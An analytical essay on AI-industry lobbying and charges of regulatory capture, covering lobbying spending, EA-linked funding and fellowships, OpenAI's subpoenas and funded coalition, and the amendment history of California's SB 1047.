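Lobbying reports measure effort, and they show that lobbying on AI has grown quickly. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) found that more than 3,500 federal lobbyists, about a quarter of the total, worked on AI issues in 2025, 168 per cent more than three years earlier. The count includes anyone who reported lobbying on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles even once, so a hospital's lobbyist who raised AI in a single meeting counts as much as someone who worked on frontier models all year. Software and services companies employed only 30 per cent of these lobbyists, according to Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*.

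Spending has risen too. Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). In the same quarter of 2026 it spent $2.11 million, while OpenAI spent $1.53 million and Nvidia $2.15 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). These were records for the three companies, though UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026) notes that Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter.

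The totals are imprecise. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, put the three companies' combined spending at $7.5 million, but the amounts in their filings add up to $5.79 million. According to Infobae, the figures differ because Nvidia used the tax code's definition of lobbying and the other two used the definition in the lobbying law.

Even a correct total wouldn't show how much a company spent on any one bill. Anthropic's filing also covered children's online safety, export controls and the electricity costs of data centres. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that declared spending does not show that a decision changed.

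### Who supplies evidence to federal agencies

In a November 2026 study, Tran and colleagues tested a more specific idea, the theory of information capture, which is that companies gain control over rules by giving regulators more technical material than anyone else can match or check. If companies do this through public comments, their comments should contain more evidence than other people's.

The researchers collected comments from 40 dockets, the public files that federal agencies open when they propose a rule or ask for information. They began with 13,698 comments and removed attachments shorter than two pages, copies from mass campaigns and some other files, which left 2,664. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then extracted each citation and the sentence that used it. To check the model, the team annotated 101 documents by hand. The model scored between 0.81 and 0.86 for the different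 kinds of citation on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false citations and has a maximum of 1. It scored 0.70 for identifying authors' affiliations.

The results were the opposite of what the theory predicts. In comments of equal length, businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation:

| Commenter | Citations compared with a business comment of equal length |
|---|---|
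| University | 2.4 times |
| Civil-society organisation | 2.3 times |
| Government body | 2.2 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 times |
| Individual | 0.6 times |

Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations cited no more research than businesses did, but they cited legal sources 3.3 times as often. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms write informally and leave the legal case to their associations. If so, the figures for individual firms understate what industry as a whole supplies.

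Self-citation also did not distinguish businesses from other commenters. Of 779 commenters, 55.8 per cent cited their own organisation's work at least once, with no reliable difference between types. But 38 commenters made 2,093 of the 3,817 self-citations, or 54.8 per cent. They were 13 civil-society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. Tran and colleagues conclude that the danger of information capture through comments comes from a few organisations that repeatedly cite their own work to regulators, rather than from industry in general.

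They therefore found little support for the idea that public comments *alone* let companies capture regulators, but companies also lobby officials, testify to Congress and speak to the press. Many of the dockets had not led to a rule, so the team could not test whether any citation changed a rule. A company may also submit its own figures without citing anything, and an official may value those figures more than a long list of articles.

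Information capture is partly about volume, but the main comparison holds the length of comments constant, so it also can't show whether businesses gained an advantage by writing more. Findings about federal agencies don't automatically apply to legislatures, where a bill's author can accept an amendment without inviting public comment.

### Earlier studies of preferences and capture

To measure preference attainment, researchers first need to know what each group wanted. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) established this for an early stage of the EU AI Act by analysing 505 responses to a 2020 European Commission consultation, including 201 from businesses and 109 from non-governmental organisations (NGOs). Respondents rated the importance of six kinds of mandatory requirement, such as human oversight and record-keeping, from 1 to 5. Businesses averaged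 4.18, academic institutions 4.54 and NGOs 4.72. Businesses wanted laxer rules than the others but still rated the requirements as important, and the gap was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors.

The study did not compare these preferences with the final law. The consultation also predated ChatGPT and the fight over general-purpose models, so a company's answers in 2020 may be a poor guide to its demands in 2023.

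Wei and colleagues asked instead how companies exert influence. In January and February 2024 they conducted 17 interviews with policy experts from government, research and civil society, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Agenda-setting came up as an important channel in 15 interviews and direct advocacy in 13. Influence through academia, for example by funding research, came up in ten. Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy. They mainly feared weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against their competitors.

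The sample was small, and the researchers chose it partly through referrals. The counts show which channels experts worried about, not which ones changed a law. The interviews took place before any American frontier-model laws had passed, so they can't settle whether SB 53 or the RAISE Act involved capture.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, presented in June 2026, Birhane, Angius and colleagues are much more alarmed and call capture an emergency. They classified 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. Two people labelled each article independently. They chose identical labels for 21 articles and had no label in common for 35, then settled the differences by discussion. The mechanisms include lobbying, political donations and "playing victim", all of which companies may try without success. The study is a useful catalogue of tactics, but, as Birhane and colleagues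 acknowledge, it does not measure how much capture occurs.

### The capture charge against Anthropic

In August 2026 David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, repeated his accusation that Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, describes the exchange that followed. Sacks was using the term in Stigler's sense. He argued that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict regulation that only it could easily comply with, and that this would make start-ups and open-source developers disappear. This would count as capture only if the public also ended up worse off.

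The claim about fear is the hardest to test because it depends on motive. It also matters less than it seems, since Anthropic could sincerely fear AI and still profit from regulation. Academics such as Bengio and Hinton have given similar warnings, so legislators did not need Anthropic to alarm them. Sacks would have to show that legislators would have passed weaker laws without the company. That is difficult to show for SB 53, which began with its nonprofit sponsors.

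On competition, Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has favoured exempt firms below a certain revenue or training cost, or apply only to the most capable models. He also said he wanted to leave room for open-weight models while addressing their particular risks.

The exemptions weaken the charge about start-ups more than the charge about mid-sized rivals. SB 53's heavier duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue. If compliance cost $10 million a year, that would be 2 per cent of revenue for a company at the threshold, but only about 0.015 per cent for Anthropic at the annual rate of $65 billion that Kahn reports. The rule would favour the larger company, though perhaps not by enough to matter. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run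 costs a billion dollars.

Sacks also warned that a regulator would become "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license American drivers. He argued that models would wait in long queues for approval while China went ahead. Kahn responded that San Francisco's restaurants also face many rules, which probably suit large chains better than small owners, yet the city has more than 3,000 restaurants and diners benefit from food-safety law. A restaurant is far cheaper to start than a frontier developer, so the comparison is weak evidence about competition in AI. But Sacks's objection applies to a system of prior approval, which SB 53 does not create.

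Anthropic's past lobbying is some evidence against Sacks. The company proposed dropping most of the enforcement that SB 1047 allowed before any harm occurred, which would be odd for a firm trying to keep rivals out. The proposal would make more sense for a firm that wanted comfortable rules for itself, which is the other version of capture.

A dated record of every clause that Anthropic asked legislators to add or remove would do much to settle the matter. Researchers would also need each developer's compliance costs, and the number of new competitors and open-weight releases before and after the laws took effect. Sacks would have a strong case if Anthropic had pushed to extend costly duties to smaller rivals and those rivals had then left the market, but not if it had mainly supported duties on companies its own size and new rivals had kept appearing. Accusations of capture also deserve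 some suspicion, because Wei and colleagues found that companies often make them when it suits their interests.

### The capture charge against OpenAI, Meta and investors

Critics of the companies that resist regulation in turn accuse wealthy firms of buying weak rules. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a nonprofit, claimed that all the money was on the side of no regulation and no accountability, according to Infobae. The main example of this spending is Leading the Future, a super PAC network that had raised more than $100 million by November 2025. Lau and colleagues name Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among its donors. Meta also set up two super PACs.

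Steinhauser's claim is too broad. Anthropic supported SB 53 and spent more on federal lobbying than OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026. Brockman's donation also does not establish OpenAI's position, because an executive can give money that his company would not. Not all industry lobbying aims to block rules. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, said in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) that the lobbying was as much about winning government support for the industry as about deterring regulation.

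The next claim is that the money changes what politicians do. In Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*, Brendan Fischer of the Campaign Legal Center said that a few megadonors were pressing officeholders to follow the industry's agenda "regardless of what voters actually want". The article also describes events that suggest such an effect. One of the network's committees spent $118,350 against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Shortly after the advertisements began, Transformer reported that Governor Hochul was considering a weaker version of his bill.

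The timing fits the charge but does not prove it. The advertisements targeted Bores, not Hochul, and California had just enacted a milder law that she could copy, which gave her another reason to change the bill. Her office's drafts and meeting records could help distinguish these explanations. If her staff wrote the changes before the campaign against Bores began, the advertisements did not cause them, although private lobbying still might have.

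Leading the Future says it wants better regulation than the states can provide. It called the RAISE Act part of a patchwork of state laws that would slow American progress and help China win the race for AI. An affiliated group announced a $10 million campaign for a single federal law. A federal bill that overrode state laws but imposed audits and incident reporting on the donors' own companies would test the group's claim. If the donors supported it, their objection to the patchwork would look sincere, but if they opposed it, it would be reasonable to conclude that they objected to the requirements themselves.

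Even then, the critics would have to show that the public lost something by it. For the RAISE Act, that would mean showing that the original bill's ban on unreasonably risky releases would have kept a dangerous model off the market.

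## Effective altruism-linked groups and the networks that oppose them

Accusations of capture usually include a claim about who is really behind a bill. Opponents of SB 1047 often said it was effective altruism (EA). Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, reports that Garry Tan, the chief executive of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, responded to a list of the bill's supporters with ties to EA by writing, "EA just doing EA things." Some of the groups on the list had taken money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. That funding is worth knowing about, but it has no bearing on whether a developer should have to test a model before releasing it.

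### What counts as a link

Organisations are called "EA-linked" because of their funding, staff or declared aims. Each of these ties needs its own evidence, because an organisation can easily have one without the others.

Funding is the easiest link between these groups to trace. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, supply most of its money. Coefficient Giving publishes a database of its grants, and Politico's investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (13 October 2023) reported many of the larger ones.

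| Recipient of Open Philanthropy money | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2017 | $30 million |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | 2019 and 2021 | $97 million in two grants |
| First group of Horizon fellows | 2022 | Nearly $3 million |
| Center for AI Safety | By October 2023 | $12.5 million in four grants |
| RAND Corporation, for research on advanced AI | April 2023 | $5.5 million |
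| RAND Corporation, for research on biosecurity | May 2023 | $10 million |

Grants alone are not a reliable guide to a recipient's position on AI legislation. OpenAI is in the table, but the money it received was for safety research, not for a share of the company, and it opposed SB 1047 seven years later.

Tallinn gives separately from Open Philanthropy. He also led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021 and helped found the Future of Life Institute, so he links organisations whose connection doesn't appear in Open Philanthropy's database.

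### The label applied to hard cases

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that co-sponsored SB 1047, has the clearest link to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety*, a page in its grants database, lists a grant of $5.16 million in November 2022 and describes the centre's work as technical research and building up the field. When Open Philanthropy gave another $4.03 million in April 2023, it added "advocacy" to the description, so it knew the group had political aims. In October 2023 it made an "exit grant" of $1.87 million, meant to last about a year, and Scott Wiener introduced the bill four months later. Open Philanthropy's money therefore probably helped keep the centre running throughout the campaign, but the funder had already decided to leave, so it doesn't seem to have been directing the campaign.

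Encode is harder to classify. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, when she was 15, to campaign against a California ballot measure on the use of algorithms in bail decisions. Its first campaign therefore concerned a present harm rather than an extinction risk. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, was previously senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy funded. This staff tie links Encode to effective altruism only indirectly, through another organisation.

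The Future of Life Institute counts as effective altruism-linked because it aims to steer AI away from large-scale risks and because of its connection to Tallinn. Most of its money came from elsewhere. Elon Musk gave $10 million in 2015, and in 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave digital tokens worth about $665 million. A researcher who counted only Open Philanthropy's grants would badly underestimate the institute's funding.

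Economic Security Project, whose California affiliate co-sponsored both of Wiener's bills, began in 2016 as a campaign for a guaranteed income. It has no obvious tie to effective altruism, though one of its founders, Chris Hughes, started Facebook with Moskovitz, a connection a critic could easily cite as a link. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, an even clearer case, is funded by its members' dues and has its own disputes with AI companies. Its support for SB 1047 is a good reason not to infer a link to effective altruism from a group's position on a bill.

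Anthropic has more personal ties to the movement than any of these groups. At the time of Politico's investigation, Luke Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's senior programme officer for AI policy, sat on Anthropic's four-member board. Moskovitz had joined the company's 2021 investment round, which raised $124 million. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, was married to Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive and a former roommate of her brother Dario. But Anthropic asked Wiener to remove most of SB 1047's provisions for enforcement before harm occurs, while the Center for AI Safety was sponsoring the bill. Their disagreement over the bill's most important clause makes it unlikely that the network was acting on a single plan.

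### When the label informs

The label "effective altruism-linked" is useful when a writer specifies the tie and the tie helps explain what a group does. The Center for AI Safety's grants help explain how a young nonprofit could afford to campaign for a state bill. Its stated aim helps explain why the bill covered catastrophes rather than biased hiring software.

The policy researcher Dean Ball, in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, uses the effective altruism label both well and badly. He reports the centre's funding and quotes Calvin's explanation that it set up a separate lobbying arm after policymakers, including Wiener, approached it with questions. He also notes that the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded a start-up that might have sold compliance services if the bill had passed. Hendrycks later said he would give up his stake. It was fair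 to raise this conflict of interest, but it had nothing to do with effective altruism, since any director with the same stake would have had it.

Ball tries to explain Wiener's views on AI through housing policy. Open Philanthropy had given about $5 million to groups that want cities to allow more building, including $500,000 to California YIMBY, which sponsored one of Wiener's housing bills, so Ball finds it "not surprising" that Wiener agrees with effective altruists about AI. The grants show that Wiener and Open Philanthropy had a common ally on housing, but they aren't evidence about his views on AI. Many people who share Wiener's views on housing opposed SB 1047.

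### How fellowships place staff in government

Congressional offices have small budgets and few people who understand AI, so fellowship programmes recruit specialists, pay their salaries and lend them to offices. A placement usually lasts a year, but the programme and the office may agree to extend it. The office gets free expert help, and the fellow gains experience that often leads to a permanent job. The nonprofits American Association for the Advancement of Science and TechCongress run programmes of this kind.

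The Horizon Institute for Public Service caused a controversy. It started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. In 2023 Politico found that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen Horizon fellows working on AI in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators leading the work on AI legislation for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

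The legal basis for these placements is often the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets outside organisations lend staff to the government. The lender does not always bear the cost. Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* describes how Ben Buchanan went from Georgetown University's CSET to the Biden White House. CSET depended almost entirely on Open Philanthropy for funding at the time, but while the university kept paying Buchanan's salary, the federal government reimbursed it every month.

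Critics of Horizon cited by Politico made two complaints, one about its backers' financial interests and the other about which dangers Congress would address. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said that fellows should not draft laws on subjects where their backers stand to gain, and he saw Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic as a conflict of interest. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a licensing system would entrench those two companies. The second complaint came from Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who co-wrote the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. He thought that Congress might legislate on AI only once and would waste the chance on remote dangers.

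Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that the charge about money was misguided. He argued that rules for frontier models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic in particular and leave smaller firms free. Moskovitz promised to put any return on his Anthropic shares back into philanthropy. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the programme pursued no policy goals, did not choose fellows for their beliefs about AI and did not send them to particular offices. He would not say how much of its current funding came from Open Philanthropy. Most of the senators' offices said that fellows worked under supervision, and one said that its fellow specialised in biosecurity and did little on AI.

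The complaint about money is the weaker one. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners", which is evidence against the claim that the company's allies were arranging a licensing law for its benefit. Moskovitz still has an interest in Anthropic's success, but his promise makes personal profit an unlikely motive.

The complaint about attention is better supported. According to a programme document from August 2022, Open Philanthropy would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, although applicants did not need to hold any particular worldview. People worried about catastrophe are still more likely to apply to a programme with that origin. An office that borrows its only AI specialist from Horizon will probably hear more about pathogens than about tenant screening.

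Politico did not show that a fellow wrote a particular clause, or that a senator adopted one because of a fellow's advice. Open Philanthropy's description of the programme included "drafting legislation", so it is reasonable to assume that some fellows did draft. The fellowships clearly provided access, but any influence they had on federal law produced little legislation. Congress never passed Blumenthal's licensing plan or anything like it.

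David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, made a more modest request for full disclosure of where fellows come from and who pays them. This would be useful whatever one thinks of Horizon, because staff members could then weigh a fellow's advice as they would a lobbyist's. Zwetsloot said he would prefer a government with enough experts of its own, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower it.

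### The opposing networks

Opponents of strict rules for frontier models also have a network. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* (2024) described a "loosely coordinated campaign" led by IBM and Meta that included the chipmaker Nvidia, smaller AI companies, Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said in 2023 that frontier models left him "freaked out". A year later he told Politico that he would need to know what the threat was before he could legislate. The timing is consistent with the lobbyists' claim that they succeeded, but Lieu's question was sensible and he might have asked it without them.

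The tests of money, staff and aims also apply to these organisations. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz have direct ties to the industry. Meta would have had to comply with SB 1047, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in companies whose value depends partly on regulation. The firm also helps finance the super PAC network Leading the Future. Fortune (2025) reported that the network backs sympathetic politicians in both parties. Public First campaigns for candidates on the other side of the regulation debate.

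Trade associations depend on their members for money and represent them. CCIA's members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, and TechNet is run by and for technology executives. An association's tax return gives its total income, but not how much each member paid or how much the association spent on AI. This makes its funding harder to trace than that of Open Philanthropy's grantees. It also makes its position on a bill harder to interpret, because the association may speak for its most worried member or for the average one.

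The Chamber of Progress has features of both a trade association and a think tank. It takes money from technology companies, including Google and Amazon, but says that they have no vote or veto over its positions. CSET makes a similar claim about its funder Open Philanthropy, and told Politico that it kept "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations. The two claims are equally credible without further evidence, and a better test of each organisation's independence is whether it has ever taken a position that its donors disliked.

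When Ball wrote his article, he worked at the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank that Koch has long helped to fund. Koch's money is a poor explanation for Ball's views on AI, just as a housing grant is a poor explanation for Wiener's. Ball's argument that the bill would hurt open-source developers should be judged on the text of the bill.

In 2024, Meta reported spending about $24.4 million on federal lobbying and Anthropic about $720,000. OpenAI spent $1.76 million that year and some $3 million in 2025, according to Futurism's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*. Meta outspent Anthropic by about 34 to 1, but the comparison is rough because Meta's total also covered privacy, competition and children's safety online. The ratio may not hold for later years, since Anthropic spent almost three times as much in a single quarter of 2026 as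 in all of 2024.

These figures leave out much of what each network spends. Lobbying reports do not count research grants or most fellows' salaries, on which EA-linked funders have spent far more than on lobbyists. CSET's $97 million does not appear in any of them. The reports also omit election spending and the articles and conferences that companies finance. A critic can make either side look outspent by choosing which kinds of spending to count.

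### What a funding tie can prove

A grant gives the recipient more capacity by paying for lawyers who can draft a bill and staff who can spend months in Sacramento. A grant also suggests that the funder and recipient share some goals. It does not show that the funder chose the recipient's position, because funders look for people who already agree with them.

In April 2023, the month of Open Philanthropy's $5.5 million grant to RAND, the RAND scientist Jeff Alstott emailed a detailed AI licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations set up by the founder of eBay. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He also wrote that it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said that the draft wasn't final and that Open Philanthropy's grants had no bearing on its recommendations.

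The secrecy looks bad, and a staff member who received the proposal would have wanted to know about the grant. But Alstott was already a well-known effective altruist, and so was RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, who controlled how RAND spent the money. Open Philanthropy most likely gave RAND the money because people there already held these views. To show that a funder dictated a clause, we'd need more evidence, such as a condition in the grant agreement, wording that first appeared in the funder's papers, or a recipient that changed its position soon after the money arrived. The same standard applies to Google's funding of the Chamber of Progress.

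### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In August 2025, while legislators were still debating SB 53, a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to Calvin's home. Encode received one as well. OpenAI issued the subpoenas in Elon Musk's lawsuit over its conversion into a for-profit company, and it wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics. By October, at least seven nonprofits had received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

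Calvin waited until 10 October, after Governor Newsom had signed the bill, to give his account publicly because he didn't want a quarrel between Encode and OpenAI to overshadow the bill. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, reports Calvin's view that OpenAI used Musk's lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, but Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to it.

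Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had entered the lawsuit by filing its brief and had not fully disclosed its funding, so it was reasonable to ask whether a competitor was helping it. He said that subpoenas were routine and that lawyers normally begin with broad requests and then negotiate. He also said that the process server had phoned Calvin in advance, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 but had only suggested ways to harmonise it with other rules.

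Kwon published OpenAI's nine requests to Encode, and they are the best evidence in the dispute. *OpenAI #15*, on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, reproduces them. In one, OpenAI asked about donations from Musk, and even Mowshowitz, who is scathing about the company's conduct, did not fault that request. In others, it asked for a list of every donor, with dates and amounts, and for all documents and communications about SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI", including any involvement by Musk. Two of the nine named Meta and Mark Zuckerberg. OpenAI claims on its page about the lawsuit, *The truth about Elon Musk and OpenAI*, that Musk coordinated with Zuckerberg against it, which explains those two requests but not why it needed a nonprofit's correspondence about a state bill.

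OpenAI's position on the bill was also less neutral than Kwon suggested. Goldman reports that the company had asked Newsom's office to treat developers as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the EU's code of practice for AI. By Kwon's account, OpenAI had signed the European code and tested its models with the federal government. The change would therefore have let OpenAI satisfy California's law through commitments it had already made. Calvin had good reason to see the request as an attempt to weaken the bill, although it wasn't formal opposition and the EU code has demanding provisions too.

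Other recipients were less connected to Musk's case. Tyler Johnston is the only employee of the Midas Project, a watchdog that had organised an open letter about OpenAI's restructuring. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, reports him saying that the Midas Project's tax return showed income below $75,000 the year before, so if Musk was paying, he was being "very thrifty about it". The San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology reportedly had to answer a request about SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed almost a year before.

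In August, a judge who had allowed OpenAI to investigate Musk's takeover plans said the court was reconsidering after seeing how much OpenAI was trying to obtain. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that he could hardly see how the funding of these groups was relevant. One of OpenAI's own team leaders, Joshua Achiam, wrote that "this doesn't seem great".

OpenAI was entitled to ask Encode whether Musk had paid for its brief, but the request for everything about SB 53 went well beyond that. It is harder to establish whether the company meant to frighten its critics, since broad first requests are common and Kwon says the focus was always Musk. Whatever the motive, the requests burdened the recipients. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin thought saved it thousands of dollars or perhaps tens of thousands, and it refused to hand over its private communications.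 Johnston could not buy legal insurance afterwards, and at least one insurer mentioned the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. If groups can expect this after lobbying for a bill, some smaller ones will decide not to lobby for the next one.

### A child-safety coalition with one funder

A few months later OpenAI faced questions about its own hidden funding. In 2025 its lobbyists had fought a California bill on chatbots and children that the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media had co-sponsored. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* notes that Newsom vetoed the bill in October. Common Sense Media then proposed a ballot measure, and OpenAI proposed a rival one. On 9 January 2026 Common Sense Media (2026) announced that it and OpenAI had merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which would require companies to estimate users' ages and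 would ban advertising aimed at children.

Other advocates disliked the compromise. In March, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) joined a letter that called on OpenAI to withdraw the measure because it was too narrow and limited families' ability to sue. By then the measure's backers had put it on hold to negotiate with the legislature, and a new Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition was asking child-safety groups to endorse a list of fairly uncontroversial policies, such as age checks and limits on advertising.

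Many of the coalition's emails did not make clear that OpenAI, its only funder as of April 2026, was paying for it. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* cites a San Francisco Standard report that some groups had given their support without knowing about OpenAI's funding, and a January Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had pledged $10 million to promote the act. One nonprofit leader, who didn't want to accuse anyone of lying outright, called the emails "pretty misleading". At least two groups left the coalition. Josh Golin of the children's group Fairplay had refused to join, saying he didn't want OpenAI to write its own rules for dealing with children.

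The coalition's members and an OpenAI executive replied that they were fighting for the country's strongest law on children and AI, according to *Le groupe qui milite en faveur de l'obligation de vérification de l'âge*, a French account of the dispute. Their reply may have been sincere, but it did not address the complaint that groups had not known whom they were joining.

OpenAI's tie to the coalition is much stronger than a grant to an existing organisation with its own views. OpenAI supplied all the money, and Futurism reports that lawyers working for the company founded the coalition. Legislators who saw a list of children's groups would have assumed the support was independent, when some of those groups had not known that an AI company was behind the request. Common Sense Media is a different case, because it had campaigned against OpenAI's position before the two reached a public compromise.

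OpenAI later became more open about its role. In a letter of 28 August 2026 supporting a new chatbot bill, SB 1119, OpenAI (2026) reminded Newsom of its "leadership on the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act". SB 1119 would require age checks, independent audits and limits on targeted advertising, all of which many child-safety groups also want. If the coalition had been as frank in its March emails, some of those groups might still have endorsed its policies.

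## How outside groups sponsor and amend a bill

A group's funding helps explain how it could afford a campaign, but a bill's drafts are better evidence of what the campaign achieved. SB 1047 is unusually well documented. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* lists ten amended versions between March and August 2024, and several groups put their demands in dated letters, so many of the changes can be matched to a request.

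### Who proposed SB 1047

Scott Wiener put forward an outline in September 2023 and introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author supported the bill, quotes a New York Times report that Wiener got the idea at "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the technology. The blogger adds that his own former girlfriend had also explained AI risk to Wiener. If this is right, Wiener was already interested in the problem, and the sponsors' main job was to help him turn that interest into a bill and find allies for it.

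The three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund (the centre's lobbying arm), Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Astral Codex Ten presumes that the Action Fund supplied the technical expertise. Economic Security's contribution is easier to see in the bill's text. The group wanted CalCompute, a public computing cluster that academics and others could use without raising money from investors, and Astral Codex Ten reports that "someone made some kind of deal" to combine the two projects in one bill. This account relies on anonymous supporters and is vague about who agreed to what, but it would explain why a bill about catastrophes also contained a plan for cheap computing.

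Encode Justice helped widen the coalition. Dean Ball, who opposed the bill, wrote that Encode had recruited more than a hundred members of SAG-AFTRA, some of whom didn't believe in catastrophic risk. The sponsors also wrote to committees, explained the amendments to the public and supplied quotations for press releases. A release from Senator Scott Wiener's office quoted them alongside Geoffrey Hinton, who called for "legislation with real teeth".

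### How the opposition grew

In spring 2024 the bill had few organised opponents. The California Senate Judiciary Committee recorded support from "a host of tech companies and labor organizations" and opposition from the Chamber of Progress and a coalition of industry associations. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May.

On 18 June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) listed 39 supporters and 19 opponents. Many of the supporters were small AI companies and safety-research groups. The opponents included the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association, which have no obvious stake in frontier models. The California Chamber of Commerce had written a letter on behalf of a coalition of trade associations, and joining such a letter takes an association almost no effort.

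By the end of August more than 150 organisations and individuals had come out against the bill. Opponents outnumbered supporters by more than 3 to 1 in a Senate analysis, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. This suggests there were around 50 supporters, barely more than in June, while the number of opponents had multiplied. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, who had once worked for the Assembly privacy committee, said that venture-capital firms had activated a network of AI companies. That could plausibly explain the fast increase, though some of the new opponents, such as members of Congress and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, were not AI companies.

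The tally is a poor measure of public opinion because it counts a mayor, a company and a national association as one name each. Opponents commissioned a poll with a heavily slanted question. Supporters replied with a poll whose wording the two sides had worked out together, and it found Californians in favour by 62 to 25 per cent, according to Astral Codex Ten. Even a fairly worded poll on an obscure bill mostly measures reactions to a short description of it, but this one makes it hard to argue that the legislature was defying the voters.

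### A complaint that made the bill stricter

The Assembly privacy committee rewrote parts of the bill in June. The draft had let a developer exempt a model from most duties by certifying, before training it, that it would have no hazardous capabilities. CalChamber pointed out that nobody could test a model that did not exist yet, which put developers in "a perpetual catch-22". The committee seems to have accepted the point, but it responded by removing the exemption, which made the bill stricter. Every developer above the threshold would now have to write a safety protocol and assess its model.

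The committee also made outside audits compulsory from 2028. In the draft, developers were to "refrain" from releasing dangerous models, which arguably meant only that they should try not to, so the committee replaced this with a prohibition.

Wiener promised the committee more changes. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he would restructure enforcement, expand protection for whistleblowers, move CalCompute to the state's universities, fill out the membership of a supervisory board, and narrow an exemption for harms based on public information. Most of these changes appeared in the August amendments. He made these promises a month before Anthropic's first letter, so not all the August changes the company liked can be credited to it.

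### The August amendments

On 23 July Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, about SB 1047. The company took a "support if amended" position, promising its support only if legislators made all the changes it requested, and attached specific edits to put its "deterrence model" into law. The National Venture Capital Association also lobbied Wicks. Its *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024), dated 6 August, warned that the bill could "stifle innovation" and harm California's economy.

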